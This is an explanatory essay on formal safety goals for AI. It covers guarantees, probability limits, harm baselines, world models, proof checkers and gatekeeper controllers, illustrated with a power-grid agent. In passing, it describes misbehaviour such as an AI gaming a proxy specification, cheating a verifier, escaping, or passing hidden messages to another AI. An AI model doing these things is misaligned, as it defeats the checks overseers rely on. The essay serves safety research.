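# What safety guarantees for advanced AI could mean: proofs, risk limits and long-run minimisation

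## Three ways to state a safety goal

AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harms range from unfair decisions about individuals to, in the worst cases that researchers discuss, human extinction. Most of this research is about making systems safer, which presupposes some idea of what must be true of a system for it to count as safe. A safety goal states that condition. People write safety goals in three forms, as a guarantee that a harm will not happen, an upper limit on its probability, or a requirement to make the risk as small as possible.

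To compare the three goals, suppose a company puts an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions by itself) in charge of opening and closing connections in an electricity grid. The agent issues 1,000 switching commands a day for ten years, about 3.65 million in all. The harm is a blackout affecting more than a million people, and B is the event that at least one such blackout happens during the ten years.

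### The three goals in words and symbols

As a guarantee, the goal is that no such blackout happens in any case that the stated assumptions cover:

∀ w ∈ W: B does not happen in w

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∈ means "in". W is the set of covered cases, and each w is one complete course of events, consisting of the weather, the demand for power, the equipment faults and every command the agent issues. The claim is false if a blackout occurs in even one covered case. The goal doesn't cover storms worse than any in W, so a blackout during such a storm would not refute the claim.

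As a limit on probability, the goal is that the chance of a blackout over the ten years is at most p:

P(B) ≤ p

Here p is a number that someone has chosen, such as 0.01. A blackout can still happen when this goal is met, because events with a probability of 1 in 100 sometimes happen.

As minimisation, the goal is to choose the option with the least risk:

choose the π ∈ Π for which P(B | π) is smallest

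Here π is one option, such as a particular design for the agent, and Π is the set of all available options. P(B | π) is the probability of a blackout if the company picks π. The formula has no threshold p, so it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

The last two goals can pull apart in both directions. Say the limit is 1 in 100 and the company has two designs, one with a blackout probability of 1 in 200 and one with 1 in 10,000. Both meet the limit, and the company may take the cheaper one. Minimisation requires the second, whatever it costs. Now say the best design available has a probability of 1 in 20. Minimisation tells the company to install it, while the limit tells the company to leave it alone. (If "keep the human operators" is also in Π, minimisation might favour that. A lot depends on who draws up the list.)

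Engineers can already write such goals in the notation of PRISM, a program that analyses mathematical models of systems with random behaviour. The "for all" form, from the manual's *Non-probabilistic Properties*, would be `A [ G !blackout ]` for the grid agent, meaning that along all paths of the model (A), at every moment (G), there is no (!) blackout. If this is false, PRISM produces a path that leads to a blackout. The other two forms come from the manual's *Property Specification*. `P<=0.01 [ F<=T blackout ]` checks whether the probability of a blackout at some point (F) within time T is at most 0.01. `Pmin=? [ F<=T blackout ]` computes the lowest such probability across all ways of making the model's open choices. The first two queries return yes or no, but the third returns a number, so someone has to judge whether it is low enough.

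Where the model leaves choices open, the second query, `P<=0.01`, is true only if the probability stays at or below 0.01 however those choices are made. It therefore tests the worst strategy, unlike `Pmin`, which searches for the best one.

"For all" is also slightly stronger than "probability 0". If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability of never seeing heads is 0, yet an endless run of tails is still possible. The two conditions are equivalent in a model of the grid agent with finitely many steps and finitely many outcomes at each step, because every possible path then has positive probability. A blackout probability of 0 therefore means that no possible path contains a blackout.

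### Harm, probability, risk and the world model

B is a harm event that either happens or does not. Its definition sets a strict threshold, so a blackout that reaches 990,000 people is not an instance of B, and one that reaches 20 million counts the same as one that reaches 1.1 million.

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an event is. Tossing a coin many times gives a good estimate of its probability of landing heads. Nobody can run the same grid for ten years a thousand times, so the probability for the grid agent has to be estimated from a model, tests or both, and the estimate is only as reliable as they are.

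"Risk" is a more ambiguous word. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists several technical meanings, including an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value, which is roughly probability multiplied by size. In the grid example, these would be the blackout, a bad switching command, 1 in 100, and the average number of people cut off. Suppose one design has a 1 in 100 chance of a blackout that affects 1.5 million people, and another has a 1 in 200 chance of one that affects 20 million. The second design has the lower probability of a blackout but the higher expected number of people affected, 100,000 against 15,000. Two people who both want to "minimise risk" could therefore choose different designs. In the three goals above, risk means probability.

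Connecting a command to a blackout also requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Given the present state of the grid and the command "open this connection", the model has to predict which lines take the extra load, which of them trip and who loses power. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, one can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, one could check that the agent never issues a command on a forbidden list, but not whether its permitted commands ever black out a city.

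### A bound is evidence and a limit is a decision

The p in P(B) ≤ p can come from a risk bound or a risk limit. A risk bound is a justified statement that the probability of a defined harm is no higher than a given number, and engineers derive it from a model or from data. A risk limit is the highest probability of that harm that someone has decided to accept. It is set by a regulator, a company board or a public vote, and can't be found by measuring the grid.

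If the regulator's limit is 1 in 100 and the engineers can justify a bound of 1 in 500, the agent passes. If the best bound they can justify is 1 in 20, the agent fails, but this doesn't show that it is dangerous. Its true blackout probability might be 1 in a million, and the engineers' analysis might be too weak to show it.

Dalrymple and colleagues keep this distinction in their definition of a "guaranteed safe" system. The description of what is acceptable includes society's risk criteria, which people would ideally settle by collective deliberation. A separate checking procedure, the verifier, then produces a guarantee about the system. In the formal definition, the verifier's result has to fall within a permissible set.

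Everyday usage doesn't always separate bounds from limits. The PRISM manual calls the 0.01 in `P<=0.01` a "bound", although it is a limit that the user types in as a requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues also call a limit a "bound" in one of their examples, a system that screens DNA sequences and checks that the risk of harmful use stays "below a conservatively specified bound".

### What people ask for when they ask for safety

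The word "safe" does not specify which goal the speaker has in mind. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus even on which research belongs to the field. They favour a definition that covers any project aimed at "preventing or reducing" harms from AI, which includes both the first and the third kind of goal. The word also leaves the harm unspecified. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) observes that bridge designers are responsible if the bridge collapses, but traditionally not if people throw things off it onto passing ships, so one always has to ask what the bridge is meant to be safe against.

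Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set the strictest goal in *Provably Safe Systems*. They want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, so that it provably meets requirements written by humans. They call this "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". In their view, an owner who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons must refuse to run any version without a proof that it obeys those rules in every case.

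Tegmark and Omohundro insist on proof because they have an adversary in mind. A flaw that only one command sequence in a billion would trigger hardly matters if commands arrive at random, but it matters a great deal if a hostile and very capable system is searching for that sequence. They also argue from logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof. Because real computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may well find.

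The paper makes its "only path" claim in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker claim is that proof is the only path which guarantees safety, which is close to true by definition if nothing short of a proof counts as a guarantee. The paper also claims that its approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. This is a much stronger claim, since a world without proofs could still turn out fine. Not all the proofs it proposes are "for all" guarantees, however. The research problems at the end include developing proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits.

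At the other end is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Although he is one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, he says in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he is not asking for "provable" alignment (roughly, getting an AI to do what people want) or for absolute certainty that an AI will not kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some enormous engineering task with a "less than fifty percent change [sic] of killing more than one billion people".

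In the notation above, this is P(B) ≤ p, where B is a terrible outcome and p is just under one half. The demand includes doing the task, because otherwise a useless object would meet it; he remarks that a sponge is very safe. He thinks that whoever got that far could probably bring the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort, and at one point he lowers the bar again, to a significant chance that anyone survives. He is a pessimist because he expects people to miss even this goal, not because he sets a strict one, and he complains of readers who mistake his despair for perfectionism.

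His number also differs from an ordinary risk limit. A regulator who allows a 1 in 100 chance of a blackout presumably considers the remaining risk tolerable. Yudkowsky would accept odds as low as slightly better than even because he believes the present course will almost certainly kill everyone.

Minimisation goals tend to be worded less strictly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine how researchers might steer technical work to reduce the risk of human extinction. They focus on extinction rather than catastrophes in general partly because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They specify the harm with some care, but their aim is to reduce the risk, and they set no probability at which the work would be done.

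Hansson argues that safety in engineering can't be reduced to this third form, with "safe" just meaning "low risk", because a calculated probability leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis puts the probability of sinking extremely low, and lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per expected life saved. He argues that a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway. This seems right, and it is as much an objection to careless use of limits as to minimisation. The grid agent's 1 in 500 can be trusted only if the bound allows for errors in the model behind it.

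### Why "guarantee" causes trouble

Most of the confusion comes from the word "guarantee". In a strict sense, a safety guarantee is a claim that a defined harm cannot occur in any case covered by stated assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word more broadly. Their guarantees include a formal proof that the system always meets its specification, relative to the world model; a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning one that is never below the true probability if its assumptions hold; and an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computer runs for longer. Their scale of verifiers runs from level 0 to level 10. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a proof of safety is the special case where the bound is 0.

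The mathematics is sound, and treating proof as the end of a scale is rather elegant, but the certainty applies to different things. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. Given the model, the 1% limit is certain, but the component may still overheat. The converging kind of guarantee is weaker still. Ammann grants that its estimate cannot be trusted at any given moment, because the computation may not yet have found some of the ways to fail.

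Ammann wrote that piece partly to answer critics who had taken "guarantee" to mean a failure rate of 0%, a reading she calls a false dichotomy between total certainty and mere estimates. The definition supports her, but the critics' reading fits ordinary English and several passages in which Tegmark and Omohundro promise "never". A guarantee about the grid agent covers only the cases in W, so the company still needs monitoring to notice when the real grid has drifted outside them. One person who commented on Ammann's post thought monitoring a system after its release was an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would follow if a guarantee covered everything that could happen.

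## Defining the harm and the system the goal covers

The three goals for the grid agent all refer to the same blackout event, B. If a regulator and an engineer define B differently, the engineer's bound of 1 in 500 is of little use to the regulator. A safety specification is an exact description of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. It must define the bad event and whose systems can be responsible for it, and sometimes also what would have happened otherwise.

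### Bad events that nothing later undoes

Computer scientists gave "safety property" a precise meaning in the 1980s. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that are acceptable. P is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it:

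if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

Here σ is a run, σᵢ is its first i states, β is any way of continuing from there, and ∉ means "is not in". For the grid agent, σᵢ might end at 18:04 on a winter evening in year three, when the number of people without power exceeds the limit. Even if engineers restore the supply within the hour, the ten-year run still contains a blackout.

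A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens. For example, "every outage eventually ends" is a liveness property. An outage of any finite length so far doesn't refute it, because the power could still come back. "Every outage ends within four hours" is a safety property, because it fails as soon as an outage passes four hours.

A goal such as "the AI remains beneficial" has to be made more precise before it fits either description. If it means that the benefits outweigh the harms in the long run, no record of harm so far can refute it, because a large enough benefit might still come. If it means that some measure of benefit never falls below a threshold, it is a safety property, but someone has to choose the measure and the threshold.

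Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed goal can always be split into these two parts. Their follow-up, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), explains that splitting helps because the two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad event. To prove liveness, one shows that some quantity, such as the number of homes awaiting reconnection, keeps falling and can't fall forever.

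The AI literature uses "safety" more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important specifications of correct behaviour in general. In the strict sense, the safety property is that B doesn't happen. A limit such as "at most 1 in 100" applies to the probability of breaking that property, and isn't itself a safety property because no single run can break it.

### Outputs and outcomes

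The grid agent's list of forbidden commands is a specification on outputs, and an auditor can check compliance from the agent's log. "No more than a million people lose power" is a specification on outcomes. The command "open connection 212" might be harmless at 3 a.m. but start a chain of failures at 6 p.m., when a neighbouring line is out for repair. An engineer could write a rule about inputs and outputs that bans the command whenever sensors show that line is down, but would need a world model to know which combinations of sensor readings and commands to ban.

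In *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) accepts that input-output specifications can express some useful properties. One is adversarial robustness, which roughly means that small malicious changes to an input don't change the answer. But these specifications can't express any physical kind of safety.

The formal definition in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues makes the dependence on a model explicit. A specification is a function

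ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]

where Π is the set of policies (rules for choosing actions given what the system has seen and done so far) and M is the set of world models. For the grid agent, ψ could be the probability of getting through ten years without B. The same policy might score 0.999 in a model where lines fail independently and 0.9 in one where each failure overloads the next line.

Outcome specifications are much harder to write when the outcome can't be measured directly. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. This needs less knowledge of the world, but checking it means reliably finding out what the system believes, which is difficult with a black box.

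### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The grid examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Specification | What it might look like for the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes down no safety requirement |
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions and preferences | Experienced operators watch the agent and say whether they trust it |
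| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Avoid major blackouts", with a language model deciding what is major |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | No line exceeds its rated load for more than a minute |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states | "No hospital loses power during an emergency", with a trained network recognising emergencies |
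| 5 | Formal rules that AI composes from parts, all of which humans audit | AI drafts thousands of rules for lines and substations, and engineers check them |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties, at great effort | Engineers define every way in which switching could injure people or wreck equipment |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The rules also settle who should lose power first in any conceivable shortage |

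The condition "if it worked" would be hard to meet. B is roughly a level 3 specification, since it only requires counting people without power. A correct level 3 specification may well be worth more than a level 6 one with a mistake. Level 7 seems to mark the end of the scale more than it describes a specification anyone could plan to write.

The paper also requires that a specification can be satisfied completely, to relieve optimisation pressure, the incentive to keep looking for ways to score higher. An agent can fully meet the requirement "keep the probability of B at or below 1 in 100". But an agent told to "deliver as much electricity as possible" never finishes, so it always has a reason to run the lines a little hotter. Safety specifications can therefore include bounded reward functions but not unbounded evaluations of the state of the world.

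A bounded score isn't enough by itself. The probability of avoiding B can't exceed 1, but an agent told to maximise it could keep trying to raise it from 0.9999 to 0.99999 and beyond for as long as it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues treat boundedness as a minimum requirement for complete satisfaction. If the goal is instead to reach a threshold such as 0.99, the agent can stop once it gets there.

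### Harm compared with what?

B counts every large blackout, including one that a hurricane would have caused no matter who ran the grid. The company might think this unfair. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis that replaced Dalrymple's, Ammann suggests that a specification could cap the chance of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". Dalrymple's version similarly counted harm to people who would have escaped it if the AI had done nothing.

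Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this kind of comparison into a formula. The harm of an action is the average of

max(0, U(baseline) − U(actual))

where U measures how well things turn out for the person affected. The maximum with 0 stops gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but treatment 1 kills nobody. Half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

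For a blackout that either happens or doesn't, the harm is the probability that it happens with the agent and would not have happened under the baseline. Imagine 10,000 equally likely ten-year courses of weather, demand and equipment faults, with a large blackout in 100 of them when the agent is in charge. These invented figures compare the agent with three baselines:

| Baseline | Blackout under the baseline | Blackout under both | Only with the agent (harm) | Only under the baseline (benefit) |
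|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody issues any commands | 9,900 | 99 | 1 | 9,801 |
| Human operators | 200 | 60 | 40 | 140 |
| The previous software | 50 | 20 | 80 | 30 |

If the regulator's limit is 50 in 10,000, the same agent passes against the first two baselines and fails against the third. It also fails with no baseline, because all 100 blackouts then count.

The comparison with human operators is the awkward one. The agent halves the number of blackouts, but it causes 40 that the operators would have avoided, and someone has to decide whether the 140 it prevents make up for them. Identifying the 40 is also difficult, because nobody can run the same ten years once with the agent and once with the operators. Outcome statistics therefore don't show which blackouts the operators would have avoided, and Richens and colleagues stress that the calculation needs a causal model. Based only on the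 totals of 100 blackouts with the agent and 200 with the operators, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 100 blackouts.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for judging harm on a power grid, because almost every blackout would also happen if the controller did nothing, and so wouldn't count as harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the same problem with impact regularisers, which penalise an agent for changing its environment too much. Inaction may be safe for a cleaning robot, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent compared with inaction isn't penalised for side effects that inaction would also have caused. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with a policy that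 experts know to be safe, but they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible.

It's also unclear what doing "nothing" means. It could mean that the company never installs the agent, in which case the human operators stay at their desks, or that the agent stops acting in year seven, when the operators may have left long ago. Comparing the grid with its starting state avoids this question, but *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes that such a baseline counts all natural change as a side effect, so the agent would be blamed for population growth.

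This matters for ARIA's proposal because both versions of the thesis list electricity grids as a possible application. Both also propose a backup controller, and "doing nothing" would make more sense if it meant switching to that controller.

Even with a sensible baseline, a measure of harm can miss real harm. Suppose the agent's faulty command causes a blackout at 17:59, and a storm would have caused the same blackout at 18:00. If we simply compare the two outcomes, we find almost no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, but surely the drone harmed them. The paper's definition counts this as harm because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the bomb, while holding fixed the fact that the rebels didn't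 kill anyone.

Beckers and colleagues also replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harm. They argue that a doctor may follow the guidelines and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the baseline, the harm is zero by definition. Under the third baseline, a grid agent that copied the previous software would also be assigned zero harm.

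The default utility is also disputable. A waiter who gets no tip seems harmed in the United States, where tips make up much of a waiter's income, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because people who disagree about harm can see that they disagree about the default. That seems right, but a regulator still has to choose a default. For a limit that protects the public, plain B may be the better choice, since people without power have little reason to care what the old software would have done.

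### Whose systems count

"The agent" could mean one running copy of a program or the whole system that includes it. If the company runs forty copies, one per region, a claim about each copy by itself does not cover what happens when several of them respond to a fault by shifting load onto the same line.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define the system broadly, as a "macrosystem" of AI models, other software and people. Their example is OpenAI's millions of copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing how the company deploys the system. The case also covers a fixed setting and period, and extending the period requires a new assessment.

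For the grid, the macrosystem might include all forty copies, the demand forecasts they use, the alarms and the staff on duty. The company's safety claim can then rely on an operator stopping a bad command, but it must also account for an operator sleeping through the alarm.

Under this definition, a macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems that belong to the macrosystem or originate from it. The phrase "originate from" covers stolen copies. The definition includes both misuse and an AI acting by itself. It has no condition about intent, so honest error should count too, for example when a dispatcher types 500 megawatts instead of 50 and the agent acts on it. Dalrymple's programme thesis has a narrower priority, focusing particularly on harm that comes from within the system itself. Harm caused by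 a hacker feeding the agent false readings clearly falls within Clymer and colleagues' definition, but a specification with Dalrymple's focus might not cover it.

Clymer and colleagues then break "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes that must not happen. One is that a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) leave the company's servers. The argument that this won't happen has to cover both the AI's behaviour and the company's security, since outsiders could steal the weights without the AI's help. For the grid, the list might include a wrong command, a hijacked agent and a failure to act during a storm. Breaking the goal down this way makes each argument easier to check, but the arguments don't cover any route to a blackout that's missing from the list.

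This boundary still covers only one developer's systems. A rival's agent may run the neighbouring grid, and the two agents could together cause a blackout that neither would have caused alone. A government worried about blackouts from any AI needs a specification that covers every developer's systems, including some that no single company can inspect.

### Vague harms and proxies that fail

Some philosophers doubt that the concept of "harm" can be relied on this heavily. Beckers and colleagues quote Bradley, who calls it "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with more coherent concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is vague, since in borderline cases people dispute whether anyone has been harmed.

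Counting people without power avoids the vagueness, but the count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The number of outages affecting more than a million people is a fair guide to how well the grid serves people as long as nobody is optimising for it. An agent that optimises hard to avoid B might instead cause ten outages that each affect 900,000 people, which satisfies the specification because B never happens. The better the agent is at planning, the more gaps like this it can find, so Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for such a system may need to be highly accurate.

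One reply is to make the specification conservative, so that meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The company could forbid any line from exceeding 70% of its rated load and any outage from reaching 50,000 people. This makes the specification harder to game, but it also bans many harmless actions, and on a bad day it may rule out every available action. Some conservative rules in the literature go further and require that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world, which would not suit a grid controller because its job is to influence the grid.

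Another approach is to use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, perhaps learned from data about human preferences. Averaging across specifications can hide a failure on one of them. Suppose the company gives 70% weight to the one-million threshold, which the agent violates with probability 0.1%, and 30% weight to a limit on total hours without power, which it violates with probability 3%. The average is 0.97%, just inside a 1% limit, even though the agent far exceeds that limit on the second specification. Requiring the agent to meet the limit on each specification separately would catch the problem. Neither method helps if every specification leaves out the same thing. Learning from data is also difficult because most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit more than one set of preferences.

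For the grid, the best reply is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can define exactly what it means for a self-driving car to recognise every object correctly. Similarly, the company needn't define a good demand forecast if it can define overloaded lines and homes without power. This works because the final harm is physical and easy to count, so it helps much less with a chatbot whose advice might be harmful.

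Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so theirs isn't the only one with this difficulty. That's a fair reply to anyone whose own approach has the same problem, but it doesn't make any specification more accurate. They also expect AI to help by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree, and the ten outages of 900,000 are the kind of case it could find. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Whether those ten outages are acceptable is a choice about risk, and Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate over it.

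## Guarantees by proof against a model of the world

The company needs a proof to show that the grid agent meets its specification in every covered case, including untested ones. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that supplies such proofs. These proofs are about a mathematical model, so they apply to the real grid only as far as the model fits it.

### From a specification to a theorem

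The process starts with a specification and a world model, both precise enough for a computer to reason about. The verifier then searches for a certificate, a mathematical argument that the agent meets the specification in that model. A much smaller program, the checker, goes through the certificate step by step and either rejects it or accepts it as a proof.

Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA aims at theorems of roughly this form:

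∀ C ∈ I: P(unsafe | C) ≤ p

Here C is one set of starting conditions for the agent's surroundings, and I is an infinite family of plausible ones. The formula guarantees that the chance of an unsafe course of events is at most p for every C in I. A test, by contrast, covers a finite list of cases, and a good result on those is weak evidence about other cases.

The company doesn't have to trust whatever finds the proof, because a separate program checks it. A powerful AI that nobody understands can do the search, since the checker should reject the certificate if the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof.

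Their definition of a guaranteed safe system also sets a condition on the world model. It should cover every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too much. Formally, a world model is a function

m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of states of the world, A the agent's possible actions and O the observations it can receive. Δ stands for probability distributions and 𝒫 for sets of them. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of distributions over what the agent observes and which state comes next.

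The verifier also returns a set of values for the score ψ, usually a range. If the company requires ψ to be at least 0.99, a range of 0.995 to 1 passes and a range of 0.95 to 1 fails.

### A certificate worked by hand

Take a single line in the grid, and let x be its load as a percentage of its rated load. The specification is that x never exceeds 100. An invented model of the line makes four assumptions:

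- The load starts at 80 or less.
- Between one command and the next, demand moves the load by at most 3 points, up or down.
- When the load is above 90, the agent tries to switch 10 points of it to another line. Otherwise it does nothing.
- The switch works only up to a load of 95. Above that, a protective lock keeps it closed.

If d is the change in demand, the next load x′ is therefore

x′ = x − 10 + d if 90 < x ≤ 95, and x′ = x + d otherwise, with −3 ≤ d ≤ 3

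The obvious approach is to show that a load of at most 100 stays at most 100 after every step. That is false. From 99 the load can rise to 102, because the switch no longer works. The proof needs a stricter condition that is a true invariant. A barrier function h provides one if it meets three requirements:

1. h(x) ≤ 0 for every possible starting load.
2. h(x) > 0 for every forbidden load.
3. If h(x) ≤ 0, then h(x′) ≤ 0 for every allowed d.

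The function h(x) = x − 93 meets all three requirements. The starting loads give −13 or less, and the forbidden loads give more than 7, so the first two hold. For the third, if the load is at most 90, the next load is at most 93, so h(x′) ≤ 0. If the load is between 90 and 93, the switch works and the next load is at most 93 − 10 + 3 = 86. The load starts on the safe side of the barrier and no step can take it across, so it stays there.

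A checker would reject h(x) = x − 97. At a load of 96 the switch is locked, so the load can rise to 99, and h goes from −1 to 2.

The accepted certificate covers all 3.65 million commands in two short cases. No amount of testing could cover every possible ten-year sequence of demand. Even if demand could only fall by 3 points, stay the same or rise by 3 at each step, the number of sequences would have about 1.7 million digits.

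The company has proved that, in this model, the load never exceeds 93% of the rating, for any starting load up to 80 and any sequence of demand changes within 3 points. It has not proved that real demand changes will stay within 3 points. If a steelworks starts its furnaces and the load jumps by 6, it can go from 90 to 96, where the switch is locked. The company also has not proved that the sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads 5 points low, the agent first reacts when the true load is above 95, which is again too late. The line that receives the extra 10 points isn't in the model, so the agent could overload that line and start a blackout without contradicting the theorem.

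A real grid has far more variables, and a neural network might choose the commands. Ammann accepts that it may be impractical to find a neat formula that proves such a grid stable. One alternative is a neural certificate, a neural network trained to serve as h. Training one may be feasible when writing h by hand is not, and checking it is still far easier than finding it.

### Unpredictable people

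The demand changes in this model have no probabilities. They lie between −3 and 3, and the proof covers every value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and remark that such a model would itself be an AGI. The world model can instead list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check that the specification holds for each one. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and it is one way to handle Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that isn't described by a single probability.

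Suppose a human dispatcher can send up to 2 extra points of load down the line at any step. The load can now go from 90 to 95, so the old barrier at 93 fails. A barrier at 95 works, because the switch then brings the next load down to at most 95 − 10 + 5 = 90. If the dispatcher can add 4 points, no certificate exists, because the load can go from 80 to 87, 90, 97 and then 104.

The proof fails in that last case even if the dispatcher would add 4 points only once a century, because the set doesn't include how often people do things. A larger set makes the assumptions safer but the theorem harder to prove, and if the set is large enough, the agent can't be certified for any useful job.

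In a reply to critics, Ammann defends models of this kind as "sound overapproximations", which allow everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Such a model can be vague and still support a guarantee. The company can show that the line stays below 100 without predicting whether the load at noon will be 71 or 74.

### Checking commands instead of the agent

A proof about a large neural network's internal workings may not be feasible, so the usual proposal is to put a gatekeeper between the agent and the grid. The gatekeeper lets a command through only if it can show that the result is safe. Ammann describes one version, the "black-box simplex architecture", which pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier has to show only that the backup could still take over after the advanced controller's next move, not that the advanced controller is always safe.

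In the line model without the dispatcher, the 90-point rule can be the backup. Suppose an advanced agent proposes a command that would change the load by a points. The gatekeeper allows it if

x + a + 3 ≤ 95

and otherwise uses the backup rule for that step. At a load of 85, a command that adds 6 points passes, since the worst result is 94. A command that adds 8 points could lead to 96, so the gatekeeper refuses it. The load never exceeds 95, whatever the advanced agent proposes. The agent could have a trillion parameters, and the proof would be the same.

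The guarantee now depends only on the one-step prediction and the backup. This greatly simplifies the problem for the line, but it helps less where nobody has a safe backup. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shortening that period reduces how much the verifier has to prove.

A permitted output could still do harm in ways that the specification omits, for example by carrying a hidden message to another AI. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. This could work for some mathematical problems, but a grid controller usually has many acceptable commands, so the company could only limit how much information the choice among them conveys.

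### Which models and verifiers are good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The grid examples are again illustrations.

| Level | World model | What it might look like for the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | The agent learns from old switching logs |
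| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts the loads after each command |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | AI proposes many grid models, and engineers check that it gives enough weight to the standard ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps made with AI, that experts audit in full | Engineers go through every equation and failure rate |
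| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof connects the model of line heating to basic physics |
| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | "Never issue a command on the forbidden list", whatever the grid does |

Level 0 has no world model because nobody has stated the assumptions, and level 5 has none because the proof doesn't need any. Level 5 can't rule out blackouts, because in some possible world a blackout happens whatever the agent does. Even level 4 leaves gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physics alone doesn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, you can't tell from the laws of physics which of the company's lines has a corroded joint.

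A system can mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Hand-built models are easiest to understand, and engineers already use them for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars. For something as complicated as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the modelling, for example by writing programs that people can read and audit.

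This is their full scale for verifiers:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit and compare the results |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details, to cover more cases |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that uses only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | A similar search that also uses the system's internal states |
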